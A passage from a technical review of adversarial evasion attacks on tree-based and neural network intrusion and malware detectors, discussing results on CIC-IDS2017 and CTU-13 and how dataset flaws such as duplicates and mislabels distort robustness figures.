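| Botnet (Neris) | Neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | Random forest | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
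| Film reviews | Neural language model | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |

None of the flows that PGD produced could have come from real traffic, yet training on them protected the botnet detectors completely. The result was the same for two other botnet families. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by showing that PGD and FENCE moved flows in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. On the Neris data, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

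For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and AIMED moved the files much farther than PGD did. Increasing the number of PGD examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training on impossible inputs therefore seems to help when those inputs resemble the real attacks in direction and size.

Only the malware model was a tree ensemble, so the perfect botnet result may not apply to trees. PGD needs a gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a neural network and retrained the forest on the resulting examples. Poor transfer between the two models could explain part of the failure, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because training on examples from MoEvA2, an evolutionary attack that respects some feature constraints, did not help either (75.8% accuracy).

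The malware result is a reason to match the changes allowed in cost-aware training to those made in real attacks, though the study did not test cost-aware training.

### Recent tests of tree-based detectors

Zaro attacked a random forest and an XGBoost model on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion dataset. The attacker could change each of the 42 features by up to ε standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. For a typical feature, ε = 0.2 allows roughly a doubling and ε = 0.5 a fivefold increase. Zaro used the MILP to search for evasions within these limits.

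At ε = 0.2, the search proved that the forest still detected at least 99.8% of the attacked flows and XGBoost practically all of them. At ε = 0.5, it proved rates of at least 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. These ordinary models were far more robust than the forests on CTU-13, or those that Rajhans and Khawarev attacked by changing every feature independently.

Zaro suspects, but did not verify, that his trees rely on replies and flags that the attacker cannot change. The other differences between the studies could matter as much. A botnet operator can change incoming traffic, and most of the numeric features in the CTU-13 study depend on the four that the attacker increases. The changes in that study could also be relatively larger. For instance, adding 1,024 bytes to a 100-byte flow makes it about 11 times as large.

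The altered flows in Zaro's main experiment were mostly inconsistent. He checked eight identities, such as bytes per second equaling total bytes divided by duration, and on average the changes broke them in 74% to 93% of the flows. When he recalculated the derived features after every step of a black-box attack at ε = 0.5, detection hardly changed, going from 99.8% to 99.7% for the forest and from 99.3% to 99.4% for XGBoost.

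The proofs cover every flow within the limits, including impossible ones, but not a real change that pushes a derived feature beyond its limit or alters the server's replies.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a much worse result: a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM with ε = 0.01. Since a forest has no useful gradient, the altered inputs presumably came from another model. Even a small ε can allow large changes. If a feature that runs from 0 to 1 gigabyte is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is 10 megabytes. Values of ε from different studies are comparable only if the features have the same scale.

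As a defence, *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds XGBoost and LightGBM to an ensemble of four other classifiers, on the grounds that their stepwise outputs are hard for gradient-based attackers to exploit. It tests the defence with FGSM and ZOO. ZOO largely failed against XGBoost models that Square could easily fool, so a good result under these two attacks would not show that the ensemble is robust.

A limited search found no study that trains tree ensembles with explicit attacker costs on intrusion data. Both the greedy algorithm and GROOT could do this with a box constraint on the base counts.

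Even a detector that passes such a test may miss a different kind of attack. Zaro also removed one attack family at a time from the training data and measured how much of that family the models detected. The forest detected 76.2% on average and XGBoost 40.2%, although both were almost perfectly robust to changes in known attacks. For unseen port scans, the rates were 48% and 10%. An attacker might therefore find it easier to switch to another technique than to disguise a flow, and per-feature costs do not account for that option.

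### How dataset flaws distort robustness figures

CIC-IDS2017 contains five days of traffic from a test network. The 2025 survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists errors that users have reported in CIC-IDS2017 and related datasets, including duplicate packets, wrongly constructed flows, incoherent timestamps and labelling problems. Each of these errors can affect a robustness figure differently.

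Duplicate flows can inflate a detector's robust accuracy as well as its ordinary accuracy. With a random split, copies of the same flow can end up in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorising them. Zaro found 384,746 exact duplicates among about 2.1 million flows, or 18%, and removed them before splitting the data.

Removing exact copies still leaves nearly identical flows from the same attack session. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest, the share of flows missed under attack at ε up to 0.2 rose from 0.2% with a random split to 1.5% for the forest and 1.8% for XGBoost. Both models remained robust. Incoherent timestamps would make this kind of test unreliable.

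Wrong labels can make a detector look less robust or more robust than it is. If a benign flow is labelled malicious, a good detector lets it pass, and the evaluator counts an evasion with a cost of zero. A detector that has learned the same labelling error flags the flow, which inflates its measured robustness.

Errors in flow construction are harder to notice. If the software that builds the flows splits attack connections in a characteristic way, the trees may learn to recognise the pieces. A simulated attacker who cannot change the affected features will fail, and the detector will appear robust. That protection could disappear on a network with different software.

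*Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers who use CIC-IDS2017 select different classes from it, which makes their results hard to compare. Zaro repeated his main test on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains traffic from a larger network. With ε up to 0.2, the forest detected 99.8% of attacked flows and XGBoost detected 99.1%, although he did not run an exact search this time. The same institute produced both datasets and extracted their features with the same software, so they may share some artefacts.
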